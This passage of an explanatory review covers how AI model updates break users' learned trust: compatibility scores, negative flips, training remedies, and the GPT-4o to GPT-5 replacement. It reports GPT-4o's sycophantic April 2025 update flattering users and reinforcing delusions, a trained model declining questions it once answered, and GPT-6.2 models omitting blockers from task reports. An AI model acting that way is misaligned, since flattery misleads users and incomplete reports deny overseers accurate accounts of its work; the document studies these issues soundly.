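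Bansal and colleagues make an exception for advice that users can check quickly. Someone who can verify every answer at a glance doesn't need to remember where the AI fails, so new errors in unexpected places do little harm. Mohanty and colleagues' participants were close to this situation, since they could inspect each suggested face. The exception covers fewer cases than it may seem to, because an answer can be easy to read and still hard to check. Steyvers and colleagues found that people could barely tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones.

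Reliable confidence scores would also make an update less harmful, because the doctor would see a low score when the new classifier was likely to be wrong about an elderly patient. But Bansal and colleagues caution that classifiers' scores are often poorly calibrated. An update could also change what a given score means, which the doctor would then have to relearn.

Where checking is slow, the importance of compatibility depends on how much the update improves the AI and how much a wrong answer costs. For a user who knew the old error boundary and will eventually learn the new one, the gain disappears if the share of cases in which she accepts an extra wrong answer reaches

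$$\frac{\text{increase in accuracy} \times \text{gain from a right answer}}{\text{cost of a wrong answer}}.$$

In CAJA this is $0.05 \times 4 / 16$, or one object in 80. If Marvin had improved from 80% to 95% and a wrong answer had cost only 4 cents, it would have been $0.15 \times 4 / 4$, or about one in seven. Players could then have made quite a few mistakes while relearning and still earned more than with the old model. When the improvement is small and mistakes do serious harm, as in much of medicine, a few new errors where users have learned to trust the AI are enough to make the old model the better choice for people who know it well.

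## Training a new model to keep what the old one got right

A developer can calculate an update's compatibility score before any user sees the new model:

$$C = \frac{\text{inputs both models get right}}{\text{inputs the old model gets right}}.$$

Developers can also try to raise this score while they train the new model, although doing so sometimes costs accuracy.

### How low the score can go

Two accurate models can't be completely incompatible. Suppose the old model is right on a share $a_1$ of inputs and the new one on a share $a_2$. The new model is then wrong on $1-a_2$ of the inputs. At worst, all of those errors fall on inputs the old model got right, which leaves $a_1-(1-a_2)$ that both get right. So

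$$C \ge \frac{a_1+a_2-1}{a_1}.$$

When Marvin went from 80% to 85% accuracy, the lowest possible score was $0.65/0.80$, or about 0.81, even if all of the better Marvin's errors were new. Bansal and colleagues write that the score is 0 in that case, which is a slip. It is 0 only if the new model fails on everything the old one got right, which can't happen when the two accuracies add up to more than 100%.

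A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the lowest value it could have taken. In the invented hospital example, the score of about 98% was the lowest possible for an update from 95% to 98% accuracy. It also helps to compare the score with the value it would have if the two models' errors were unrelated. The new model would then be as accurate on the cases the old model got right as on the rest, so $C$ would equal $a_2$.

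### A penalty for breaking right answers

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce a *loss*, a number that grows as its answers get worse. For yes-or-no questions, the usual choice is the log loss,

$$L = -\left[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right],$$

where $y$ is 1 if the right answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and $p$ is the probability the model gives to yes. (The formula in the 2019 paper lacks the minus sign, without which training would favour wrong answers.) A model that gives the right answer a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.11 on that example. At 10%, the loss is 2.30.

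This loss ignores the old model, so training has no reason to preserve its successes. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call *dissonance*. It repeats the log loss on examples the old model $h_1$ got right and is zero on all others:

$$L_c = L + \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[h_1(x)=y]\cdot L.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, if the new model gives the right answer a probability of only 10%, the loss is 2.30 on examples the old model got wrong and 4.61 on examples the old model got right. The developer chooses $\lambda$ according to how much compatibility matters.

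They also tried two versions of dissonance that train the new model to imitate the old model's probabilities. One applies to every example, so the new model also learns to copy the old one's mistakes. The other, *strict imitation*, applies only where the old model was right. Both performed worse than the penalty for new errors. The researchers attribute this to the old model's probabilities, which were too inaccurate and poorly calibrated to be worth copying. If the old model gave the correct answer for a patient a probability of only 55%, strict imitation pulls the new model towards 55%, even when better data would justify 95%.

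### Reoffending, credit and hospital deaths

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea on three real datasets, predicting whether a convict would reoffend, whether a borrower would fail to repay and whether a patient would die in hospital. They simulated an update by training an old classifier on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. They used both logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and a simple neural network.

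The table shows what happened without any penalty for new errors. The researchers report each model's AUC but not its accuracy. However, the lower bound on $C$ implies that if the update did not reduce accuracy, the old model's accuracy was at most $1/(2-C)$, which is shown in the last column.

| Classifier and task | Old AUC | New AUC | $C$ | Highest possible old accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
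| Logistic regression, reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 78% |
| Logistic regression, credit | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 75% |
| Logistic regression, hospital deaths | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 62.5% |
| Neural network, reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 68% |
| Neural network, credit | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 73% |
| Neural network, hospital deaths | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 81% |

The score of 0.40 is the most striking, since it means the new classifier got 60% of the old one's right answers wrong. That is hard to reconcile with a more accurate update, because the new classifier could be more accurate only if the old one was right less than 62.5% of the time. Most hospital patients survive, so a rule that predicts survival for everyone would normally do better than that. Unless the researchers had balanced the data, either the old classifier did worse than this rule or the new one was less accurate than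 the old one.

The new model may be less accurate despite its higher AUC, because AUC depends only on how a model ranks the patients, while accuracy also depends on its cutoff between yes and no. The 0.40 is therefore weak evidence about what happens when accuracy improves. The other scores are more believable, but 200 examples is very little training data, and some of the old models' right answers were probably luck.

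The researchers then raised $\lambda$ step by step. At first compatibility improved with little loss of performance, but after about the halfway point each further gain came with a larger loss. They conclude that a developer can at least choose a somewhat more compatible model without losing significant performance. Plotting performance against compatibility for a particular task would help the developer decide how much compatibility to aim for.

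### Negative flips

Image recognition researchers have studied the same problem under a different name. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines a *negative flip* as an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Its *negative flip rate* is the number of negative flips divided by the total number of inputs, which equals $a_1(1-C)$. Other researchers use the same name for the share of the old model's right answers that the new one gets wrong, which is $1-C$.

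The two rates can be very different. On a test of 5,000 mathematics problems, one update of Mistral 7B, a small language model, got 248 of the 449 problems that the old version had solved wrong. That is 55% of the old version's right answers but only about 5% of all the problems. The 55% figure matters more to someone who had learned which problems the old version could solve, while the 5% figure is better for estimating how many mistakes the flips add overall.

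Flips occur even when a developer changes nothing of substance. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Each was right on 78.3% of the test images, but on 10.4% of the images one was right and the other wrong. Replacing the first copy with the second would therefore produce negative flips on about 5.2% of images, or one in 15 of the first copy's right answers. Training can produce many different models with the same average error, and the usual loss does not favour the one whose errors users already know.

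They tried several remedies on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. These are the results for retraining the same small network:

| Method | New model's error rate | Negative flips (all images) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| Extra penalty where the old model was right | 29.3% | 5.7% |
| Focal distillation | 30.6% | 2.5% |
| Average of 16 networks | 26.0% | 1.7% |

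The extra penalty has the same form as the one from 2019, and it barely helped. On a second image collection, of plants and animals, it raised both the error rate and the number of flips. *Focal distillation*, the researchers' own method, trains the new network to match the old one's outputs on every image, with six times as much weight on images the old one got right. This form of imitation worked much better than the penalty, reversing the 2019 result.

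The quality of the old model probably explains much of the reversal. Yan and colleagues' old network was about as accurate as the new one, so its outputs were worth copying, whereas Bansal and colleagues had trained theirs on 200 examples. Yan and colleagues' results also count against strict imitation. When they matched outputs only on images the old network got right, flips fell only to 5.3%. They argue that the new network has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the images.

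Averaging 16 networks worked best, although the old and new groups of 16 shared only their training data. Each network makes its own random errors, which partly cancel out in the average, so two averages resemble each other more than two single networks do. But running 16 networks takes 16 times as much computation as running one, which Yan and colleagues consider impractical for large systems.

Some updates also teach a classifier new categories. When Yan and colleagues increased the number of object categories from 500 to 1,000, 8.1% of the images from the original 500 became negative flips, and focal distillation reduced this only to 7.1%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) identifies added categories as the most likely cause of flips in classification. It attributes this to shrinking margins between categories, which let a slight shift in a decision boundary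 overturn even a confident, correct answer. A hospital that extends a classifier to rarer diseases should therefore retest it on the common ones.

### A different update for each user

An error introduced by an update does no harm to a user who never meets that kind of case. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update raises a classifier's accuracy on moles in general from 70% to 90% but lowers it to 60% on facial moles. She needs an update that preserves accuracy on facial moles, even if it introduces a few more errors elsewhere.

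Martinez and colleagues add the user's own history to the training loss:

$$(1-\lambda)\,(w_1 L_{\text{all}} + w_2 L_{\text{user}}) + \lambda\,(w_3 D_{\text{all}} + w_4 D_{\text{user}}).$$

$L$ is the ordinary loss and $D$ is the dissonance, each computed over everyone's cases or over the user's alone. The researchers set each weight to 0 or 1, tried eight personalised combinations, and used held-out data to pick the best one for each user. To compare methods, they plotted accuracy (measured as AUC) against compatibility and calculated the area under the resulting curve.

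Personalised updates improved this area by around 20% on average, but the gains varied widely between users. In a test where the model predicted whether each of ten students would answer a question correctly, one student's area grew by 307%. Half of the students gained less than 10%, and three of those did slightly worse than with the general update. The students whose histories differed most from everyone else's tended to gain most. This makes sense, because a general update already suits a user whose cases are typical.

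It is hard to tell from the percentages how many mistakes the method would prevent, and nobody in the experiment took advice from the model, which made predictions about the students. The method also assumes that a user's future cases will resemble her past ones, and it requires a separate model for every user. It still does not achieve local compatibility, because it protects the cases she sees most often whether or not she trusts the AI on them.

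### Language models with replaceable parts

Developers often adapt a general language model to one task by training an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights. When they replace the general model, they have to train a new adapter, and the new combination can make mistakes that the old one didn't. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) measured this problem on several models and trained a *compatibility adapter* to reduce it.

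The compatibility adapter starts as a copy of the new model's ordinary adapter and is then trained on the task's examples, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training moves the adapter's probabilities towards the old model's only when it predicts the wrong next token, and otherwise keeps them close to the new model's.

In one test, models chose the most sensible continuation of a short description. Llama 1 was right 72.7% of the time and Llama 2 72.9%, but 10.3% of all the questions were negative flips, which Llama 1 got right and Llama 2 got wrong. About as many changed from wrong to right, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have missed these changes. The compatibility adapter cut negative flips by 40%, to 6.1% of all the questions, and raised accuracy to 79.5%.

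Some of that fall came from the higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer mistakes tends to make fewer on cases the old model got right. Yan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the flip rate by $a_1(1-a_2)$, the rate expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. By that measure, flips fell from 52% of the expected number to 41%, a reduction of about a fifth. The rise in accuracy is also valuable in itself. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the adapter combines what the two versions know, much as averaging several networks does.

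They also argue that where a new model can't correct the old one's mistakes, it is better to repeat them than to make different ones. A user may know, for example, that a model always leaves tax out of a price, and add it herself. If the new version leaves out the delivery charge instead, the answer is still wrong and her correction no longer works. Neither the compatibility score nor the negative flip rate captures this change, so the researchers propose a second rate that also counts questions on which the new model gives a different wrong answer.

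### Predicting which answers will break

Knowing which answers are at risk might still help a developer who can't prevent every flip. The system could then ask a person to check those answers or send the questions back to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in five updates of language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including the Mistral update.

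On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, each new version got wrong 25% to 29% of the questions the old version had got right, while overall accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +14.2 points. Some of those lost answers were probably lucky guesses, because the models had to answer without working anything out and the old versions were right on only 28% to 42% of the questions. On school mathematics problems, where most of the old versions did much better, the new versions lost between 2.6% and 24% of the right answers.

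Sheng and Lu compared two kinds of warning sign, low confidence in the new model's answer and disagreement between the versions, as when the new model considers its own answer much more probable than the old model does. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics, while disagreement more often added useful information on harder mathematics and programming. No sign was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

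These comparisons used only questions that the old model had got right. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence separated flips from preserved answers fairly well, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85. In real use, nobody knows which old answers were right. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence suggests that the new model is wrong, but the new model also tends to have low confidence on hard questions that the old model got wrong too, and sending those back doesn't help.

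Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model in three cases. The best result came from a programming test, where this repaired 5 of 17 flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or 3 problems out of 164. In the other two cases, choosing the questions by disagreement between versions repaired more than a quarter of the flips but lost at least as many correct new answers. They also chose the signs of risk after seeing the results. A developer would have to choose them in advance and keep both models running.

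Sheng and Lu had each model always choose its most probable next token, so it gave the same answer every time. Chatbots usually choose with some randomness, so their answers can flip even without an update. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, asking it every question twice will produce negative flips on $0.97 \times 0.03$, or about 2.9%, of the questions. A developer should therefore measure how often the old model's answers flip between runs before attributing flips to the update.

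### When compatibility holds back a better model

Training a new model to stay close to an old one can preserve the old one's weaknesses. In another of Yan and colleagues' tests, the update was a larger network with more training data, which reduced the error rate from 35% to 23.8%. Focal distillation cut the negative flips from 3.6% to 2.3% of images, but it left the new network with an error rate of 28.6%. Compared with the update without it, focal distillation prevented about 12 flips per 1,000 images and added about 60 errors on images the old network had also got wrong. This is worthwhile only if a flip does at least about five times as much harm as a repeated error, which might be true if users check the cases where the old model failed and accept the rest unchecked.

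Echterhoff and colleagues got a similar result with Phi, a family of small language models. Phi 1 solved 3.4% of a set of school mathematics problems and Phi 1.5 solved 30.0%. The compatibility adapter lowered Phi 1.5's score to 27.0% and prevented almost no flips. They question whether anyone should want compatibility with a model as weak as Phi 1, and warn that the old model could pass on its biases.

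Compatibility also benefits only users who know the old model. Someone who starts after the update has no old habits to protect, so she gets only the loss in accuracy. Developers therefore have less reason to sacrifice accuracy for compatibility in a product that is gaining users quickly than in a hospital system that the same doctors have used for years.

Compatibility doesn't always reduce accuracy, however. With the larger network, the simple penalty for new errors reduced flips slightly, to 3.1%, and the error rate was 23.3%, a little lower than with ordinary training. A large enough improvement in accuracy also limits how many old right answers an update can break, even without special training. If accuracy rises from 80% to 99%, the lower bound on $C$ is 0.9875, so the update can break at most one in 80 of them. Compatibility training is most useful when the two versions are about equally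 accurate, which is also where the compatibility adapter worked best.

None of these studies of training methods tested the resulting models with users, so they show how many flips a method prevents but not whether people then make better decisions.

### When there is no single right answer

A negative flip is harder to define for summaries than for questions with one right answer. Echterhoff and colleagues scored each summary of a conversation by how many words it shared with one written by a person, and counted any drop in the score as a flip. By this definition, 49% of the summaries got worse between Llama 1 and Llama 2, about what chance would produce, although the average score rose slightly. A summary can lose points merely by using a synonym, so many of these flips would make no difference to a reader. The researchers therefore also measured the average size of the drops.

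In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied training that uses people's preferences between answers to make a language model more helpful and less harmful. They count a flip when the trained model's answer is worse than the one it would have given before training. In their example, when asked about the toughest questions in the world, the original model gives a list and the trained model avoids answering. Their method adds a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original, but only on examples where training appears to have made it worse.

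With no right answers to check against, somebody has to judge which answer is better. Zhu and colleagues used three AI judges: a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and two language models, which compared the answers directly. These are the flip rates for one training method on a general set of prompts:

| Judge | Ordinary training | With FlipGuard | Neither answer better (ordinary training) |
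|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 55.9% | 46.7% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24.1% | 20.6% | 38% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.9% | 31.9% | 25% |

All three judges found fewer flips with FlipGuard, but the choice of judge changed the flip rate more than the method did. Much of the disagreement seems to come from ties. The reward model almost always scored one answer higher, while Llama 3 often rated the two as equal. A developer who reports a flip rate for open-ended answers should therefore say who judged them and how large a difference had to be to count.

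The same training reduced the model's accuracy on school mathematics from 39.9% to 5.5%, so it must have lost at least 86% of its earlier correct answers. With FlipGuard, accuracy was 24.7%, much better but still far below the original level.

When an updated model declines a question it used to answer correctly, the flip is milder than a wrong answer because the user knows she has to look elsewhere. With CAJA's payoffs, she would lose the 4 cents she used to earn, whereas accepting a wrong answer would leave her 20 cents worse off than before. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) presents a method for teaching a model that answers questions about pictures to decline unanswerable ones. The method sets the threshold for declining by measuring, on separate pictures, how many right answers the model would lose.

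AI judges also don't account for the individual user. If a model used to answer in short lists and now writes friendly paragraphs, a judge may rate the paragraphs higher and record an improvement, while a user who had built her work around the lists would call the change a flip.

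## The replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for more than a year, with GPT-5. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. Most complaints, however, were not about the problem Bansal and colleagues found in 2019, when players kept trusting an improved version of the AI, Marvin, in cases where it had begun to fail.

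GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, from May 2024 to August 2025, which gave users plenty of time to get to know it. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), this was the longest of any model in a comparison that excludes ChatGPT's original one. But OpenAI kept changing the model under the same name, and by the spring of 2025 it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness.

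### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI had changed the model's system prompt in response, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models by rating their responses and making the highly rated kinds more likely. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down as a new source of ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new ratings and several other changes, which had each looked good separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in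 check.

The tests before launch did not reveal the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression, and it went ahead with the launch.

OpenAI worried mainly about users' wellbeing, but flattery also makes a model's agreement less informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the plans a user brings to the model are good. The old version endorses 90% of the good plans and 30% of the bad ones. It endorses 60 plans out of 100, and 45 of those are good, so she is right to treat its approval as a fairly good sign. A flattering version endorses 98% of the good plans and 80% of the bad ones. It endorses 89 plans, but only 49 of those are good, so its approval is almost no evidence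 that a plan is good. If she keeps relying on its approval as she did before, she will carry out many more bad plans.

This is much closer to the 2019 experiment than most of what happened in August. It is also hard for a user to notice, because any single piece of praise could have come from the old version. OpenAI had not announced the update, since it expected the change to be subtle.

### GPT-4o leaves, returns and leaves again

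GPT-5 became the default on 7 August 2025, and most users lost access to GPT-4o. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Protests began within hours, mostly under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Altman acknowledged the complaints a few days later and restored GPT-4o as an option.

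Paying users who chose GPT-4o did not always get it. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models during a conversation about a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had selected. Wu notes that this became a separate grievance.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. Altman had earlier promised "plenty of notice", according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026). OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said that newer models had better personalities and let users adjust the tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

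The 0.1% figure makes the group sound smaller than it was. If OpenAI counted all of ChatGPT's users, it included people on free plans, who could not choose GPT-4o. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, and 0.1% of that would be 800,000 people, though the daily number would be lower.

### Three things people said they had lost

Some users had lost their working knowledge of GPT-4o: the prompts that worked, the habits they had built around it, and a sense of its weaknesses. Others had lost a model they were attached to. Many also objected to having no choice, whatever they thought of GPT-5.

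Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts from X that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read all of them and marked which of ten themes each contained. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example by describing it as a companion, 13% described practical dependence on it, and 6% did both. More than half the posts contained none of the themes.

The practical complaints came from people who had learned the model's quirks, worked out elaborate ways of prompting it and arranged their work around its output. One user called the model a partner in a creative business and its loss "a huge blow". Lai also discusses complaints about GPT-5's quality and the loss of choice under practical dependence, so fewer than 13% of posts may be specifically about lost working knowledge.

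Only this loss resembles what happened to the CAJA players, though users may never notice it. Someone who accepts a wrong answer from GPT-5 because GPT-4o was reliable on such questions has no reason to complain unless she finds the mistake, whereas a writer can see straight away that a favourite prompt now produces dull prose. Posts are therefore likely to understate the harm that the 2019 experiment measured.

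The three losses also call for different remedies. A good description of how GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o would help someone rebuild her prompts, but it wouldn't help someone who misses a companion. Keeping both models available for longer would help people rebuild their prompts and, for a while, let them choose which model to use. People who were attached to GPT-4o mostly wanted OpenAI to keep it.

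Lai argues that taking away users' choice turned private grievances into a collective protest about rights. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Lai used one list of phrases to score how strongly each post described a loss of choice and another to identify posts that protested in terms of rights, then tested whether the two went together. No phrase was on both lists, but the rights list included words about choice and consent, and a person who complains that OpenAI took away her choice is very likely to say that she should have one. Lai therefore treats the results as associations, not proof of a cause.

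Wu followed the same hashtag for longer, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts in several languages. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort them by theme, by the reasons people gave and by what they asked for. People defended GPT-4o because of what they had gained from long use, because they doubted that its successors were adequate replacements, and because they thought OpenAI's decisions were unreasonable. They wanted the model back, and they also made demands about how a company should manage changes to a model and its retirement. Wu concludes that a new version can succeed an old one technically without replacing it for the people who use it.

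Attachment was more common in Japanese posts than in English ones. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) sorted 150 posts from 8 and 9 August into six categories and found attachment in 58 of the 74 Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of the 76 English posts (38%). Only 14 of the 150 were mainly about performance or about habits and daily life. But Naito gave each post only one category and chose the more emotional one when a post was ambiguous, so a post about both work and attachment would probably have counted as attachment.

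Naito attributes the difference between the languages to a contrast between Japanese and Western ideas of the self. A simpler explanation, which Naito also touches on, is that people writing in Japanese online may be more willing to tell personal stories. In that case the same feelings would produce different posts. Nearly a third of the English posts were jokes, memes or otherwise impossible to classify, and their writers may have missed GPT-4o too.

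### What posts leave out

All these people chose to write, and those who used #keep4o mostly did so because they wanted the model back. The percentages therefore describe the protest and don't measure how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's users. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, fewer than one for every two million people who used ChatGPT each week that autumn. Wu's collection is much larger but has the same selection bias.

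*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) analyzes 668,063 posts written between October 2022 and December 2025 on 20 Reddit forums about AI, without selecting for protesters. It uses a language model to classify each post as positive, neutral or negative about the AI it mentioned, then compares the posts from just before and just after each new release.

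They found a backlash after GPT-5 and a recovery with GPT-5.1. The backlash was unusual for an OpenAI release. On average, the share of positive posts rose by 0.9 percentage points after the company's releases, and the share of negative posts fell by 0.5. The worst-received model in the data was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose release was followed by a rise of 16 points in negative posts, with complaints about censorship, access and reliability.

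The comparison probably understates the anger about GPT-5, because it uses only posts that mention a single model, which excludes posts saying that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o. The recovery is also hard to interpret. OpenAI says that users' complaints shaped GPT-5.1, so users may have liked it better, but some may have got used to the change or stopped posting. The share of negative posts about OpenAI's models had also been rising for years, from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, so a single release can't account for all the discontent.

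None of these studies measured how well anyone did a task. If a user writes that GPT-5 is less creative, the model may be worse at her work, her prompts may suit only the old model, or she may dislike the new one's tone. Distinguishing these explanations would require an experiment in which experienced users did the same work with both models, immediately after the switch and again some weeks later. If their performance dropped with GPT-5 but recovered with practice, that would suggest that some of what they had learned about GPT-4o no longer applied.

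### Did the newer models lose their empathy?

Many protesters called the newer models cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* by running three of OpenAI's models through 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks, self-harm and romantic attachment to an AI. A clinical psychologist designed the scripts, each of which had ten user messages. Each model went through every script five times, for a total of 2,100 replies. An automated judge scored every reply from 1 to 10 on several scales.

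| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The small differences in empathy could easily be due to chance. Recognition of crises improved and avoidance of unsafe advice got worse, and both changes were statistically significant. In a conversation with a self-harming minor, GPT-4o's score for recognising a crisis was as low as 3.6 in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored two points lower than GPT-4o on avoiding unsafe advice. The scale takes off points for advice that ought to come from a professional, so some of the answers that lowered GPT-5-mini's score might have seemed more helpful to a user.

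Keeman and Keeman conclude that the perceived loss of empathy was a change from a cautious model that missed crises to an alert one that sometimes says too much. The experiment doesn't settle the matter. GPT-5-mini is not the model that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. The researchers also instructed every model to "be warm", which may have removed the difference users noticed. All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, so the scale left little room to distinguish them. The scripted user had no history with the model and sent the same next message regardless of the model's reply.

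The tests also used the API, the connection that software developers use, where a model can behave quite differently from how it behaves in ChatGPT. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 through the API and in ChatGPT. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another language model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience. Research assistants copied the simulated user's messages into ChatGPT by hand and graded the replies. GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API, and it showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT.

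Kirgis and colleagues found that in ChatGPT, GPT-4o flattered users, raised the emotional stakes, reinforced delusions or gave harmful advice about three times as much as GPT-5 did, after weighting for severity. Their two graders agreed only moderately, but the main results were the same with either one. So people who felt that GPT-5 treated them differently were probably right. Some of the warmth they missed may have been GPT-4o's habit of agreeing with them, although the study used extreme conversations and did not ask users what they missed.

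### Versions, notices and release notes

OpenAI gives developers more protection from updates than it gives ChatGPT users. Through the API, a developer can request a dated version of a model, called a snapshot, which stays fixed when newer ones come out. She can test her own cases on the next snapshot before moving to it. She can also request the "latest" version, which changes whenever OpenAI updates it. Kirgis and colleagues used the "latest" versions of two models, and when they retested them two months later, one had completely reversed its behaviour.

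A snapshot helps only if the company preserves the version that people have learned. According to Wu, the newest snapshot of GPT-4o dates from November 2024. OpenAI had said it planned to turn the version used in ChatGPT in March 2025 into a dated model, but Wu found no such snapshot. OpenAI removed the "latest" version from the API on 17 February 2026, four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, so even developers could no longer get the model that people had protested to keep.

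ChatGPT users' main protection is advance notice that a model will be retired. They had 15 days' notice for GPT-4o, but in May 2026 OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced longer periods of 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. Organisations get more time than individuals. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* let business, enterprise and education customers keep GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April 2026. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* also allows workspaces to turn on some older models for a limited period while they adapt.

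The overlap is useful mainly because it lets users compare the two models. A user can give both the same twenty questions from her own work and look closely at those where the answers differ. Fifteen days is enough for that if she knows to do it. OpenAI's retirement notice for GPT-4o described new tone controls, which address the complaint about warmth, but did not list tasks on which the newer model was more likely to fail.

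Release notes could contain such a list. After the flattering update, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models and to explain their known limitations. Three months later, Naito limited the study of posts to 48 hours. Naito's reason was that OpenAI was frequently changing GPT-5 without public documentation, so outsiders could not tell which version people were reacting to.

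OpenAI also tests a new version on a small number of users before releasing it to everyone, and after April 2025 it said that it might add an earlier test phase for volunteers. In April, it looked at thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. All of these can improve while people accept more wrong answers, so a trial that relies on them can miss a bad update. A better trial would give experienced users tasks with known answers and count how often they accepted a wrong answer from the new model that the old one would not have given.

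### A mixed update in November 2026

OpenAI's November 2026 update, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, improved some behaviour and worsened other behaviour. These models carry out whole tasks, such as preparing a document or changing a program, and then report to the user. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

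The second change matters most to people who knew the earlier model. Someone who has learned that GPT-6 Astra usually mentions problems will assume the work is complete when a report mentions none. That inference is less safe with the new version. Each extra omission is much like a negative flip, except that the user has no wrong statement to catch, so she would have to check the finished work itself to see whether anything is missing.

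This time OpenAI disclosed the problem at launch, on a page headed "Blocker Deception" in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that it was among the document's opening highlights. OpenAI also added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions. People who use the models elsewhere may not benefit from those instructions, and few are likely to read a system card.

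Although the models had impressive benchmark results, early testers also complained of unproductive loops, confusing responses and tasks that the models declared finished too soon (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). OpenAI acknowledged that it still had work to do on the experience of using the models, but thought that some of the reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. If so, their warnings were partly about a version that the public never used.

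## Do explanations help a person and an AI beat either alone?

A user whose knowledge of an AI is out of date may still judge each recommendation well if the AI explains it. A doctor who reads that a classifier rated a patient low-risk mainly because of his age can consider whether age is a good reason for that patient. Unlike onboarding, these explanations come with every recommendation and change when the model does. By 2021, researchers had reported that explanations made people more accurate at tasks from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews.

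Bansal and colleagues reviewed these experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that in every case they tabulated, the AI alone would have been more accurate than the team. In one, people predicting others' income category were right 65% of the time alone and 73% with an AI that gave explanations, but the AI alone was right 75% of the time. In another, on the nutritional content of food, the figures were 46%, 74% and 75%. When an AI is that much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy. The experiments therefore couldn't show whether people had used the explanations to judge the advice or had simply deferred to it.

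### An AI no better than its users

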